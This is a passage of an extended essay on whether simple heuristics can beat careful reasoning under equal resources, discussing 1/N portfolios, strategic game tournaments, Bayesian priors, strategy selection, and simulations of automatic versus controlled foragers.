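*1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006) gives an example of how much a small estimation error can matter. Two assets both have a true average return of 8 per cent a year and the same volatility, and they move almost exactly together. The best division is half and half, which an investor using 1/N chooses without knowing anything about either asset. If an investor using the formula estimates the first asset's return at 9 per cent instead of 8, the formula puts 635 per cent of the money into the first asset and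 minus 535 per cent into the second, which means selling borrowed shares of it. Because the two assets move together, holding one against the other seems to carry almost no risk, so the one-point error looks like a near-certain profit.

DeMiguel and colleagues made the comparison that Gigerenzer and Sturm report, testing 1/N against fourteen optimising models on seven sets of monthly returns. One of their measures was the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much the return varies. For funds covering ten sectors of the American stock market, the optimal mix chosen with hindsight had a monthly ratio of 0.38, about twice the 0.19 of 1/N. When Markowitz's formula used only past data, its ratio fell to 0.08, because estimation errors outweighed the large potential gain from optimising. No model consistently beat 1/N on any of their three measures,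 which included the amount of trading each model required.

They also calculated, from characteristics typical of American shares, the 500 years of data (more than 6,000 months) that Markowitz's formula would need with 50 assets. With 25 assets it would need about 3,000 months, or 250 years. Investors typically use 60 or 120 months. The published version, *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), gives roughly the same figures and extends them to the more refined models.

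Gigerenzer has made the 500-year figure famous, but Collins warns in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy* that the research behind it is messier than the story suggests. The figure depends on assumptions about the market's characteristics, including that they stay the same for five centuries. Some optimisers also did much better than others. One left out average returns, used only the estimates of how returns vary and move together, and did not sell borrowed shares. It had a higher Sharpe ratio than 1/N in four of the six datasets whose results DeMiguel and colleagues discuss, although only one of these differences was statistically significant. Because this model drops only the most damaging estimates, its relative success supports ignoring some information but not 1/N in particular.

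DeMiguel and colleagues say they use 1/N as a benchmark and do not recommend it. They expect optimisers to win when the data cover a long period, when the best mix is much better than an equal one, and when there are few assets. In the one dataset with only three assets, several optimisers did earn higher returns after allowing for risk, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

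### Simple rules against other players

The philosopher Kim Sterelny argued in 2003 that simple rules work in settings without an opponent, such as judgments about cities and shares, but would fail against intelligent competitors, for example when someone has to detect a liar. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig (2020), in *A Map of Ecologically Rational Heuristics for Uncertain Strategic Worlds*, tested a version of this objection with a computer tournament of one-shot games, in which two players choose at the same time and never meet again.

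Level-1, one of the simplest rules tested, uses only a player's own payoffs. The player averages what each option earns across everything the opponent might do, then picks the option with the highest average. Suppose "up" earns 10 if the opponent goes left and 2 if the opponent goes right, while "down" earns 4 either way. The averages are 6 and 4, so a Level-1 player picks "up". Under Dominance-1, a slightly more complicated rule, the player first removes any option that is always worse for the opponent than another. If left is always worse for the opponent than right, a Dominance-1 player expects right and picks "down". Against a sensible opponent, who goes right, the Level-1 player earns 2 and the Dominance-1 player earns 4.

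The tournament had ten competitors: eight heuristics, a player who chose at random, and the most elaborate method, which was to play a Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig varied the number of options from 2 to 20, how far the players' interests conflicted, and the share of payoffs hidden from the players, from none to 80 per cent. This produced 969 environments, each with 25,000 random games.

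Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2022) report in *Studies in Ecological Rationality* that Level-1 and Dominance-1 both beat the Nash method on average payoff against all opponents, on payoff against the worst possible opponent, and on average rank across every possible mix of opponents. When payoffs were hidden, Level-1's choices also stayed closer to those it would have made with full information.

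The result counts against Sterelny's prediction, but the Nash method is a weak stand-in for careful reasoning. An equilibrium strategy is the best reply to an opponent who also plays that equilibrium, and most opponents in this tournament did not. An online tool from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development lets users change the mix of opponents, and the Nash method does well in it only when most opponents fit its assumptions. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig also left out equilibria in which players randomise, because finding every equilibrium of a single game with 20 options per player would take more than eight hours. Their Nash player therefore chose at random in games that had only randomised equilibria. In games with several equilibria, they helped the Nash player by assuming it would pick the one with the highest joint payoff.

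A better reasoner would estimate how opponents actually behave and choose the best reply, but a player who meets each opponent once has little data for that estimate. Level-1 assumes that opponents are equally likely to choose each option. This assumption is biased in the same way as tallying's equal weights, but it doesn't rely on a sample of opponents, so sampling error can't affect it. The tournament kept each game's payoffs fixed, so it didn't test opponents who can change each other's incentives.

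Tit-for-tat's success in Axelrod's tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma is the best-known case of a simple rule winning a game. Gigerenzer and Brighton count this game as a less-is-more effect when the number of rounds is fixed. With the usual payoffs, players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. Over ten rounds, two tit-for-tat players earn 30 points each. Two players who reason backwards from the end would defect in the last round because nothing follows it. They then have no reason to cooperate in the ninth, and so on back to the first, so they defect throughout and earn 10 each.

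However, two players of the same type are a special case. A careful reasoner who knows that the opponent plays tit-for-tat will cooperate nine times and defect in the last round, earning 32 points to tit-for-tat's 27. Tit-for-tat's ranking also depends on how the other players play. Suppose ten players each meet every other player for ten rounds. If one plays tit-for-tat and nine always defect, tit-for-tat comes last, with 81 points to the others' 94. If one of the defectors switches to tit-for-tat, the two tit-for-tat players finish first, with 102 points each to the others' 98.

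The tournaments showed that a very simple rule can outscore complicated ones across a particular field of opponents, but not that simplicity was the reason. Always defecting and always cooperating are even simpler rules, but tit-for-tat responds to its opponent in a way that makes cooperation worthwhile for both. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig note that another simple rule, win–stay, lose–shift, also did remarkably well in later work on the game. It repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one. They refer readers to a 2015 paper by Rapoport, Seale and Colman for a more nuanced account of these successes.

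### Heuristics as extreme priors

Parpart and colleagues accept that heuristics often beat ordinary regression but deny that ignoring information is the reason. In Bayesian inference, a reasoner starts with a prior, the beliefs held before seeing the data, and revises it as data arrive. The stronger the prior, the more data it takes to change the reasoner's mind. Parpart and colleagues claim that tallying and Take-the-Best are both forms of Bayesian inference with an infinitely strong prior.

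For tallying, they start from a method called ridge regression, which chooses the weights of the cues to minimise

squared error on the known cases + θ × sum of the squared weights

When θ is zero, this is ordinary regression. As θ grows, the weights shrink towards zero, as they would for a Bayesian with a stronger prior belief that they are small. Parpart and colleagues also assume that the reasoner knows in advance which way each cue points, for example that having a football team goes with being larger. As the prior becomes infinitely strong, the weights all approach zero, but their ratios approach one. Choosing between two options depends only on these ratios, so every cue counts equally, which is tallying. In a second model, the prior concerns the overlap between cues. When this prior is infinitely strong, the model ignores overlap and, with a suitable decision rule, makes the same choices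 as Take-the-Best.

Models with priors of moderate strength fall between ordinary regression and the heuristics. Parpart and colleagues tested a range of them on the 20 data sets that had established the heuristics' reputation, with up to 115 training comparisons. A model with a prior of intermediate strength predicted best in every set. Ordinary regression also did better than tallying when both were given the direction of each cue in advance. Some of tallying's earlier success therefore arose because regression sometimes got a cue's direction wrong in a small sample.

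In the bias and variance example, with its invented numbers, a reasoner can do better by averaging the predictions of the simple rule and the flexible model than by choosing between them. If their errors are independent, the best weight for the flexible model is n/(n + 12), with the rest going to the rule, and the expected error is 60/(n + 12). At 6 observations this is 3.3, against 5 for the rule and 10 for the flexible model. At 12 observations it is 2.5, half the error of either. The flexible model's error alone is 60/n, so including the rule at its best weight reduces the expected error as much as 12 extra observations would.

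This reasoner beats the heuristic as soon as there are any data. But the weight of n/(n + 12) depends on knowing how wrong the heuristic is, and a reasoner who misjudges that can still do worse than the heuristic. With 6 observations, the right weight for the flexible model is one third. Someone who trusts the data too much and gives the model a weight of five sixths has an error of about 7.1, compared with 5 for the heuristic.

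The Bayesian reply therefore supports much of the case for heuristics. Parpart and colleagues attribute the heuristics' success to strong assumptions that roughly match the environment, which is close to what Gigerenzer means by ecological rationality. They found a better prior strength for every data set, but they did so by comparing how all the strengths scored on the test cases. A competitor has to choose one before the test. It can set aside some of its data to help with the choice, but that leaves fewer observations to learn from.

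The argument also leaves out limits on computation. Parpart and colleagues acknowledge that the intermediate models may be intractable for a brain, so people might use heuristics as efficient approximations to them. There would then be a trade-off between accuracy and effort again. With ten cues, the added calculation is trivial for a computer, so how much this matters depends on the problem and the machine.

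An approximate method can also combine features of both kinds of mind. *The ABC of heuristics* (2026) models people's judgements about which parts of a system cause others to activate. Its model uses a likelihood-free form of Bayesian inference, which compares simulated outcomes with observed ones instead of calculating exact probabilities. The comparison uses simple counts of events and ignores the rest of the data. The model matched human judgements at least as well as both full Bayesian models and earlier heuristic accounts. This is evidence about how people think, but it doesn't establish which method would be more accurate.

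In a contest with equal resources, we have to count earlier learning for both sides, since a Bayesian's prior may rest on the same experience as the order of cues in Take-the-Best. If the heuristic mind inherits this knowledge and the reasoner starts with none, the heuristic can win for a long time, but the two have not had equal data. If both have the knowledge, ignoring information does not make the heuristic more accurate than a reasoner who weighs the knowledge correctly. The heuristic can still win because it takes less effort or because the reasoner weighs the evidence badly.

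## Whether a careful reasoner can adopt the winning heuristic

The most serious objection to the claim that heuristics win while conditions are stable is that a careful reasoner can switch to the winning heuristic. If a rule of thumb keeps earning more than reasoning does, a good reasoner should notice this and start using the rule. It would then lose only the resources it used to notice, which might be very little in a long contest.

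### What the objection assumes

The objection needs four premises.

1. The reasoner is able to run the heuristic.
2. It can tell, within the horizon, that the heuristic does better.
3. Finding this out takes few resources compared with the gain from switching.
4. After switching, it runs the heuristic as well and as cheaply as its rival does.

Even if all four are true, the heuristic still wins narrowly. A reasoner that switches to its rival's rule can match the rival from then on, but it stays behind by the amount it had already lost. The objection therefore affects only the size of the win, which matters a lot when the two minds compare total earnings but not at all when only finishing first counts.

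A small advantage is also hard to detect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a heuristic is right 80 per cent of the time. A reasoner alternates between the heuristic and its own reasoning, learning only whether each answer it gives is right. It switches to the heuristic for good once it has enough trials for the expected gap between the two success rates to be twice the standard error, which measures how much the gap varies by chance. If its reasoning is right 60 per cent of the time, it needs about 40 trials of each method, and it gets about 8 fewer right answers than if it had used the heuristic throughout. If its reasoning is right 75 per cent of the time, it needs about 556 trials of each and loses about 28 right answers. A contest of 200 decisions would end before it had enough evidence to switch, and it would have lost only about 5 right answers.

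These losses are small in a contest of several thousand decisions, which supports the objection. But the example gives the reasoner only one rule to test. A real reasoner first has to find the rule among all those it might try.

### Why the ideal reasoner is not a competitor

*When does rationality-as-search have nontrivial implications?*, an AI Alignment Forum post by the blogger nostalgebraist, gives a general reason to doubt that any real agent can always find and adopt the best heuristic. Consider the rule "find the best strategy that real agents can carry out, given your observations, and follow it". This rule can compete with every such strategy because it can use any of them. But real agents usually can't follow the rule, because searching through all practical strategies is not itself practical. This may not matter to a theorist who wants to describe ideal behaviour, but it means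 that contests between real minds will usually not include a reasoner who follows the rule.

One of nostalgebraist's examples is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computer program that could be producing the observations. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2^−n, so a 10-bit program has eight times the weight of a 13-bit one. Programs lose weight when they predict badly, and the method uses the weighted average of all their predictions. For any n-bit program that assigns probabilities to observations,

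total error of the average ≤ total error of the program + n

Here the error on each observation is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened. If a rule takes n bits to write down, the average's total error exceeds the rule's by at most n bits, however long the contest lasts. For a 1,000-bit rule, the limit is 1,000 bits. This is the adoption objection in mathematical form, because it limits the extra error that comes from having to notice that the rule works.

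No computer can run Solomonoff induction, because no general procedure can tell which programs ever produce an output. The strategies in S are computable, but R, which uses Solomonoff induction, is not. Real agents can still average several models or favour simple explanations, but any program that does so belongs to S. According to nostalgebraist, the ideal theory therefore describes only the extra advantage of doing these things in a way no computer can.

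The argument is weaker when the reasoner has only a short list of rules. If it has 20 units of computation per decision and ten rules that use 1 unit each, it can run them all, track their results and follow the most successful. R is in S for that list, but not for a list of a thousand such rules. A limited reasoner can therefore adopt the winning heuristic if it is on the list, but being careful doesn't guarantee that the list includes it.

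### The dispute over strong Bayesianism

Richard Ngo makes a related criticism in *Against strong bayesianism*. Strong Bayesianism is the view that ideal Bayesian reasoning is the standard for understanding all reasoning, including that of minds far too limited to do it. Ngo compares the ideal to Blockhead, an imaginary machine from the philosopher Ned Block that only looks up its responses in a table. If the table listed the best action for every sequence of observations lasting less than a million years, Blockhead would behave like a perfect superintelligence for that long. Studying it would still teach us little about reasoning, because it doesn't reason. Ngo thinks we would also learn little from studying an ideal Bayesian, which would have to simulate every possible universe.

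He adds a dialogue in which Alice tries to become more like an ideal Bayesian. Such a reasoner never goes back to old evidence, considers every far-fetched hypothesis, holds perfectly precise probabilities and gains nothing from testing its hypotheses by making predictions in advance. Bob, a Bayesian, tells her not to imitate any of this. Non-Bayesians also give the rest of Bob's advice, such as starting from base rates and changing one's mind when the evidence changes.

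One commenter replied by comparing Solomonoff induction to the Carnot engine, a theoretical heat engine with the greatest possible efficiency. Writing the Carnot engine's equations on a car engine won't improve the car. But knowing the ideal of reasoning can help, just as someone who knows optics can sometimes work out that a line that looks bent is really straight.

Another commenter described working on a company's spelling and grammar checker and realising that its code was combining a prior with evidence. The commenter could think of no good reason why two exponents in the formula differed, which led to the discovery that the system's test data overlapped with its training data. Fixing the problem improved the checker. But a commenter who had spent a decade as a data journalist observed that people rarely use explicit Bayesian calculation as their main method for practical decisions,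 even when the stakes are high.

The spelling checker is only an anecdote, but it illustrates how an ideal can help a limited mind find a fault in a method. The adoption objection requires more, because the reasoner has to identify which of several limited methods will win, and the ideal doesn't rank them. For example, researchers knew that tallying is Bayesian inference with an extreme prior, but they had to test different strengths to learn how strong the prior should be.

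### Deciding how to decide

Even a reasoner with a short list of methods has to decide how to choose between them. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad 2022) describes someone deciding how much to save for retirement. The saver could first decide how to work out the amount, and before that, how to choose a way of working it out. This regress has no natural end, but each further level is much harder to think through than the one before, and the benefits soon shrink.

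When resources are equal, a mind has to choose its method and solve the problem on the same budget. Suppose a quick check of which method suits a problem takes 2 units of computation and saves 5 on average, so the check is worthwhile. Suppose also that working out whether to do the check takes 1 unit, which is more than the 0.3 it saves. The mind can't calculate that this extra step isn't worthwhile without doing still more thinking, so at some level it has to act without first working out whether it should.

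Some theorists try to solve the regress by finding the limit of the whole infinite series of decisions. Thorstad doubts that limited minds face this problem. He also notes that in a model by Philippe Mongin, a solution exists only if deliberation leads to the same action whatever the state of the world, which means ignoring the evidence. Jon Elster proposes stopping at some level and settling for an option that is good enough. Thorstad objects that this also requires decisions, such as what counts as good enough and which options to look at first.

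Thorstad's own answer is to treat each level as a separate decision with its own best option. At the twelfth level, the best option may be to do nothing. For lower levels, he cites a growing view that people rely largely on feelings that arise while they think, such as a sense that an answer is wrong. If so, careful reasoners also depend on a heuristic to decide when to reason.

### Learning which method suits which problem

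Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, explain how a mind could choose well without this regress. They point out that a full comparison of methods would usually take much longer than just using the most accurate one. Instead, they propose that people learn to predict each method's results from features of the problem that are easy to see:

predicted value of a method = predicted reward − (value of a unit of time × predicted time)

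This applies the value of computation to whole methods. The mind predicts each method's value as a weighted sum of features, such as the number of options, and adjusts a method's weights after using it. It also needs to keep trying methods it knows little about, so before each choice it draws a set of weights at random from those it still finds plausible and picks the method with the highest predicted value. Choosing then takes only some multiplication and addition, which Lieder and Griffiths estimate a brain could do in a fraction of a second.

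In their first experiment, 100 people learned two ways to sort a list of numbers. Cocktail sort goes back and forth through the list, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, and is fast when the list is short or nearly sorted. Merge sort combines small sorted lists into larger ones and is faster for long lists in nearly reverse order. Participants practised on 11 lists, with the experimenters telling them which method to use. They then chose a method for each of 18 new lists, knowing they would have to sort one of them.

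| Type of list | Faster method | How often participants chose merge sort |
|---|---|---|
| Long, nearly reversed | Merge sort | 81.7% |
| Long, nearly sorted | Cocktail sort | 29.8% |
| Short, nearly sorted | Cocktail sort | 27.0% |

83 per cent of participants chose merge sort more often when it was faster than when it was slower. The model did so in 70.5 per cent of simulations. The best rival model, which used categories the researchers had designed for this experiment, did so in 59 per cent. Models failed if they learned only which method was better on average, because cocktail sort was faster on most of the practice lists. Participants also had to extrapolate, because the long test lists had 49 to 64 numbers and the practice lists had at most 32.

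Eleven practice lists were therefore enough for most people to notice which method suited which list, which is good evidence that noticing can take little effort. But the experimenters had taught them both methods, so nobody had to come up with the better one. Participants still chose the slower method for more than a quarter of the nearly sorted lists.

People can also learn to use heuristics that ignore information. Lieder and Griffiths describe a 2006 experiment by Rieskamp and Otto in which adults repeatedly chose between investments. When a single attribute determined which investment was better, participants learned within minutes to ignore the others; otherwise, they learned to combine several. In a 1988 experiment by Payne and colleagues, people choosing between gambles focused more on the most probable outcome when they had only 15 seconds, or when some outcomes were much more probable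 than others. They did so without any feedback on their choices.

Lieder and Griffiths' model reproduced this switching, but only after practising on 1,440 problems, ten from each of 144 types. Participants presumably had years of practice from everyday choices. So the ability to pick the right heuristic has to be learned, just as a fitted rule does. The model also chooses a method only once per problem, and *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) contrasts this with models of planning, in which the mind decides after every step whether to continue. A reasoner that can abandon a method halfway through may do better than the model, but it also has more decisions to make.

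### Why a few methods may be enough

A longer list of methods is more likely to include the winning heuristic, but it makes choosing harder. *When Does Bounded-Optimal Metareasoning Favor Few Cognitive Systems?* (Milli, Lieder and Griffiths, 2017) studies this trade-off in simple choices between two options and in planning over several steps. It finds that the best number of methods depends on how varied the environment is and how much effort it takes to choose between methods.

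As an invented example, suppose a mind with one method scores 70 on average. If it could always use the best method for the problem without spending any resources on choosing, it would average 80 with two methods, 84 with three and 85 with four.

| Number of methods | Score if each extra method costs 2 | Score if each costs 5 | Score if each costs 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 2 | 78 | 75 | 68 |
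| 3 | 80 | 74 | 60 |
| 4 | 79 | 70 | 49 |

The best number of methods falls from three to two to one as choosing among them takes more resources. It would also fall to one if all the problems were alike, because extra methods would then add nothing. A mind in a uniform environment may therefore do best with a single rule and no ability to choose. But if the environment is a stable mix of easy and hard problems, a mind that can tell them apart may do better than one that treats them all alike.

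Milli and colleagues found that when having two methods is best, one should be fast but error-prone and the other slow but accurate. This resembles the common view in psychology that people have a quick, intuitive system and a slower, deliberate one. In *A Rational Reinterpretation of Dual Process Theories* (2021), they found that under a plausible range of conditions, the best fast system does not deliberate at all. So the mind that does best with limited resources may combine the two methods instead of relying on only one.

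People may have two systems for reasons other than limited computing power. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) explains them by a preference for simple behaviour and a second pathway that allows more complicated behaviour when necessary. Its model doesn't assume a fixed limit on resources. The fact that people have two systems is therefore weak evidence about which design would win when resources are fixed.

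### Living with a heuristic's mistakes

A reasoner that adopts a heuristic also has to accept some choices that it would reject on reflection. Thorstad gives the example of a conference traveller who books the first hotel room that costs under $150, is within five miles, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. These criteria rule out an excellent $100 room six miles away, and the traveller may end up in a barely acceptable one for almost $150. After thinking about it, the traveller would probably prefer the cheaper room.

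The economist Frank Knight wrote in 1921 that when deliberation isn't worth the time and effort, "the rational thing to do is to be irrational". Philosophers have tried to avoid this paradox in different ways. Simon held that behaviour is rational, in the sense that matters for limited minds, if it results from appropriate deliberation, so booking the worse room would be rational. Michael Slote holds that a rational action need only be good enough. Thorstad rejects both views, arguing that people who learn of such a mistake usually want to correct it rather than defend it as the rational result of a sensible method.

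Thorstad resolves the paradox by judging the method and the action separately. Using the hotel rule can be rational because a full search takes time, even when the rule leads to booking the worse room, which is irrational because a better one was available. A rational agent can therefore choose a method knowing that it will sometimes produce irrational actions.

Only the total score matters in a contest, but Thorstad's distinction affects how the reasoner should use the heuristic. If it checks every answer, it does the careful reasoning that the heuristic was meant to save. Suppose a heuristic gets 10 out of 100 problems wrong, each mistake loses 10 points, and each check loses 2 points and always catches a mistake. The reasoner loses 100 points if it never checks and 200 if it always does. If it feels doubt on 20 problems, including 8 of the 10 mistakes, and checks only those, it loses 40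 points on checks and 20 on the two mistakes it misses. The total loss of 60 is smaller than under either fixed policy.

People seem to have this kind of warning signal. Thorstad discusses a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5. In experiments with questions like this, people take longer and feel less sure than they do with similar questions that contain no trap. Some still give the wrong answer, but this doesn't prove that they should check more often, because a policy of checking only serious doubts will always miss some mistakes.

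### Copying a rival's strategy

A reasoner that can watch a rival use the winning heuristic may not have to discover it, and copying can take far fewer resources than learning the rule from scratch. In the earlier example, the trained rule takes 6,000 units of computation to learn and 1 unit per decision, and it is right 80 per cent of the time. Reasoning takes 20 units per decision and is right 90 per cent of the time. Suppose each mind has 10,000 units for 1,000 decisions.

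A mind that only reasons gets 700 decisions right, because it has to guess in the second half. The rule-user gets 800 right, or about 816 if it spends its spare units on reasoning. Suppose a third mind spends 1,000 units watching the rule-user and working out its rule, while reasoning through its own first 100 decisions. It then uses the copied rule for most decisions and has enough units to reason through 421 in all. It gets about 842 right and beats both others, because the rule-user had already done the training. It stays ahead as long as copying the rule takes fewer units than learning it did.

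How much the copier needs to see depends on the rule. To copy Take-the-Best with nine cues, it has to work out their order from 362,880 possibilities. Each choice between two cities can at best rule out half of the remaining orders, so the copier needs to see at least 19 choices. In practice it would need many more, because the top cue settles many of the choices, and the copier can't learn the order of the other cues from those. It also has to know which cues its rival is using. Some rules take practice as well, so a beginner who has been told that fielders keep the angle of gaze constant will still need practice to catch well.

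In a game, the most successful player's rule may be the wrong one to copy. In the earlier example of ten players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the nine who always defected outscored the only tit-for-tat player, so a player who copied the leaders would defect. Yet a defector who switched to tit-for-tat earned more, because it then had a partner to cooperate with. A good reasoner would have to work out what it would earn after adopting a rule, which it can't do just by comparing scores.

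Copying is also less useful in a race. Suppose two minds compete for a series of prizes, and one must see 100 of its rival's decisions before it can copy the rule behind them. If the rival wins those first 100 prizes, the copier can expect to win only half of the rest, so it stays about 100 prizes behind unless it improves on the rule. If there is only one prize, such as a house for sale, the copier learns the rival's decision only after the house is sold.

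## Contests decided by speed

In the earlier example of the shrinking prize, a mind that thought for too long could still get part of the value, but in a race the faster rival takes all of it. Psychologists have modelled what happens when many such races occur over generations, and AI researchers have recently tested language models in games and markets that keep changing while the models think.

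### A race for food

In *The evolution and devolution of cognitive control*, Tomlin, Rand and colleagues (2015) simulated a population of foragers that can act automatically or with control. A forager acting automatically follows a heuristic and eats everything it finds, while one acting with control reasons carefully about how much to eat now and how much to store for later.

The results depend on three quantities:

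- **Richness (R)** is the chance that a forager comes across food in a given time step. The main simulations used 0.005, 0.025 and 0.125.
- **Population size (N)** is the number of foragers. As it grows, two foragers reach the same food more often.
- **Control (C)** is the probability that a particular forager acts with control in any time step. With a C of 0.3, it reasons 30 per cent of the time and otherwise acts automatically.

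Every forager uses a fixed amount of energy per step. Eating restores energy, but each unit of food adds less when the forager is already well fed, so rationing gets more energy out of the same food. If two foragers reach the same food and only one is acting automatically, that one gets all of it, and the other can eat only what it has stored. If both act the same way, chance decides between them.

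A forager's fitness is its average energy. The simulation creates each new generation by copying foragers drawn at random from the last one, with fitter foragers more likely to be drawn. Each copy has a 5 per cent chance of a mutation that raises or lowers its C by 0.02. Every population starts fully automatic, with a C of zero, and evolves for 100,000 generations.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows the benefits and drawbacks of control. Suppose each find contains 4 units of food, and eating x units at once is worth √x. An automatic forager eats all 4 units at once and gains 2. A controlled forager eats one unit at a time and gains 4. Suppose also that automatic rivals turn up at a share f of all finds. The controlled forager loses all of these finds, so it averages 4 × (1 − f) per find. An automatic forager wins half of them, so it averages 2 × (1 − f/2). Control is better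 if rivals turn up at fewer than two thirds of finds. If food is so plentiful that rationing raises the value of a find only from 2 to 2.4, that threshold falls to about 29 per cent.

Tomlin and colleagues found that larger populations favoured automatic behaviour because more of the food was contested, and that richer environments favoured it because stored food was less useful. Control prevailed across the widest range of population sizes in the poorest environment. In richer environments, foragers kept using both control and automatic behaviour at some population sizes.

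In these simulations R and N never changed, so conditions were as stable as they could be. Careful reasoning still won when food was scarce and rivals were few. Stability alone was therefore not enough for the heuristic to win; it also needed many rivals or plentiful food.

The model assumes that the automatic forager wins each race. Tomlin and colleagues also tried making it win only some of the time, and report similar patterns as long as it won more than half of its encounters with controlled foragers. But the size of its advantage matters a lot. In the example above, if automatic foragers win only 60 per cent of these encounters, control is better when food is scarce, even if rivals turn up at every find.

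Another assumption favours the controlled forager, which always knows the best amount to eat. Tomlin and colleagues say their method of calculating this amount almost certainly exceeds what real agents can do, although simpler methods may come close. The forager also uses no energy on the calculation, so the two sides don't have fully equal resources.

The controlled forager is also inflexible. It never grabs the food first and then decides how much to store, although a careful reasoner would see that this wins more races. Tomlin and colleagues leave for future work reasoners that use heuristics when they face competition. The model therefore shows what a reasoner loses if it can't switch to a quick rule for the few moments when speed matters.

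### When careful agents improve conditions for everyone

In further simulations, the foragers' success changed the conditions they lived in. In one set, the population grew when average energy was above a threshold and shrank when it was below. If the threshold was low, a small population first evolved a lot of control, because few finds were contested. Control raised average energy, so the population grew, and the crowding then brought back automatic behaviour.

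If the threshold was high, only populations with a lot of control could maintain their size. Small populations died out before control had time to spread. Larger ones shrank too, but they lasted long enough for control to take over almost completely, and then they grew again.

In another set of simulations, the population stayed at 10,000 and the environment could become richer. The model assumed that innovation takes both planning and spare energy, so richness rose when average energy multiplied by average C passed a threshold. Control evolved in very poor environments but never produced enough surplus for innovation, and in very rich ones it gave too little advantage to evolve. In between, the population cycled. Control spread and made food more plentiful, which reduced the advantage of storing it. Automatic behaviour then took over, the improvements decayed, and scarcity favoured control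 again.

In both sets, careful foragers changed the environment in ways that helped the automatic ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the second half of the claim. The changes made the environment more crowded or richer, and the automatic foragers' heuristic, eating everything on sight, works best in those conditions.

Tomlin and colleagues also tested a more flexible automatic rule, under which agents ate until they reached a target energy level that could evolve over generations. Control still rose and fell, and the cycles still occurred. But they note that such a rule can't keep up when the environment changes faster than evolution can adjust the rule.

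Rand, Tomlin and colleagues (2017), in *Cyclical population dynamics of automatic versus controlled processing*, reduced the same idea to a more general model that doesn't mention food. Each agent is either controlled or automatic, and a share x of the population is controlled. The payoffs are

payoff of a controlled agent = 1 − c − w(1 − x)

payoff of an automatic agent = 1 − p

Here c is the fixed penalty for thinking, w is the extra harm that automatic agents do to controlled ones, for example by getting to resources first, and p is how much worse automatic decisions are than controlled ones in the current environment. Whichever type does better becomes more common. After a delay, p moves towards 1 − x, because innovations by controlled agents gradually make life easier for everyone.

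Rand and colleagues illustrate the cycles with c = 0.5 and w = 0.15. Putting these values into the formulas gives the payoffs at four simplified stages of a cycle.

| Controlled share of population | p | Payoff of controlled agents | Payoff of automatic agents | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.365 | 0.1 | Control spreads |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.485 | 0.1 | The environment slowly improves |
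| 90% | 0.1 | 0.485 | 0.9 | Automatic behaviour spreads |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.365 | 0.9 | The environment slowly gets worse |

Automatic agents do extremely well in the third and fourth stages, but they depend on improvements that they don't maintain. By the time the first stage returns, everyone earns less. An automatic agent can therefore earn more than other agents while its success lowers everyone's earnings.

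The delay is what keeps the cycle going. If the environment responded quickly, the population would settle with about 41 per cent of agents controlled, where both types earn the same. Cycles appear when the delay is longer than

(1 − w)² ÷ [c × w × (1 − c − w)]

which is about 27.5 units of time for these values. Rand and colleagues used a delay of 50. If c + w is more than 1, control is too costly to get started. If thinking costs anything at all, a population made up entirely of careful agents is never stable, because in the comfortable environment they create, an agent that doesn't think earns more.

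Cycles also appeared in five more complicated versions of the model, including one in which each agent used both methods and one in which the population could grow and shrink. In the basic version, cycles occur only if automatic agents harm controlled ones. If controlled agents profit from automatic ones, for example by selling them tempting but unhealthy food, the two types can coexist without cycles. But in a version where the environment starts to improve or decay at a tipping point, such profits can produce cycles if the environment responds quickly.

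Behavioral Scientist's *The Rise and Fall of Cognitive Control* gives pollution in the mid-twentieth century as an example. Planning and regulation reduced pollution and everyone benefited, but the improvement made it harder to see why the effort had to continue. The example fits the model but doesn't test it. None of these studies checks the predicted cycles against historical data.

In *Globalization and the rise and fall of cognitive control*, Mosleh, Kyker and colleagues (2020) arranged 100 agents in a ring and varied whom agents had contact with, whose behaviour shaped their environment, and whom they could copy. Each could be local (an agent's immediate neighbours) or global (the whole population).

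When automatic agents harmed controlled ones, the fully local version produced much more control than any version with a global element. A shared environment reduced control because improvements reached automatic agents everywhere. Global contact also reduced control when automatic agents did harm, but could increase it when controlled agents benefited from automatic ones.

Whom agents could copy mattered most for the cycles. When agents could copy anyone, the whole population swung between control and automatic behaviour together. Different parts of the ring were at different stages of the cycle when agents could copy only their neighbours, so the overall swings were smaller for the same delay. Mosleh and colleagues point out that a fully connected population has fewer pockets of control left to spread from after a collapse.

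In a shared environment, careful reasoners lose their advantage partly because the improvements they make also benefit rivals that use quick heuristics. This explanation would not apply to a mind that chose its changes to harm a rival.

### How long to look before choosing

A reasoner in a race may be able to save time by gathering less information, rather than by not thinking at all. Hermit crabs seem to face a choice about how much information to gather when they outgrow their shells. A crab alone with an empty shell can inspect it thoroughly, but if another crab is nearby, that crab may take the shell during a long inspection.

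Hintze, Phillips and Hertwig simulated this situation in *The Janus face of Darwinian competition*. Each player owns an urn of known value and can draw samples from another urn to estimate its average value, which is between 1 and 4. After each sample, the player can keep its own urn, take the other one or draw again. Hintze and colleagues let populations of 1,024 players evolve under three levels of competition.

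- **Indirect competition.** Each player samples alone, so it can take as long as it likes, up to 100 samples. Players compete only through how many offspring they leave.
- **Direct competition.** Two players each own an urn and sample from the same third urn. The game ends as soon as either decides, and a player that is still sampling keeps its own urn.
- **Extreme competition.** There are only two urns, and each player samples from the one that its opponent owns. If one takes the other's urn, the opponent is left with the urn that the first player gave up.

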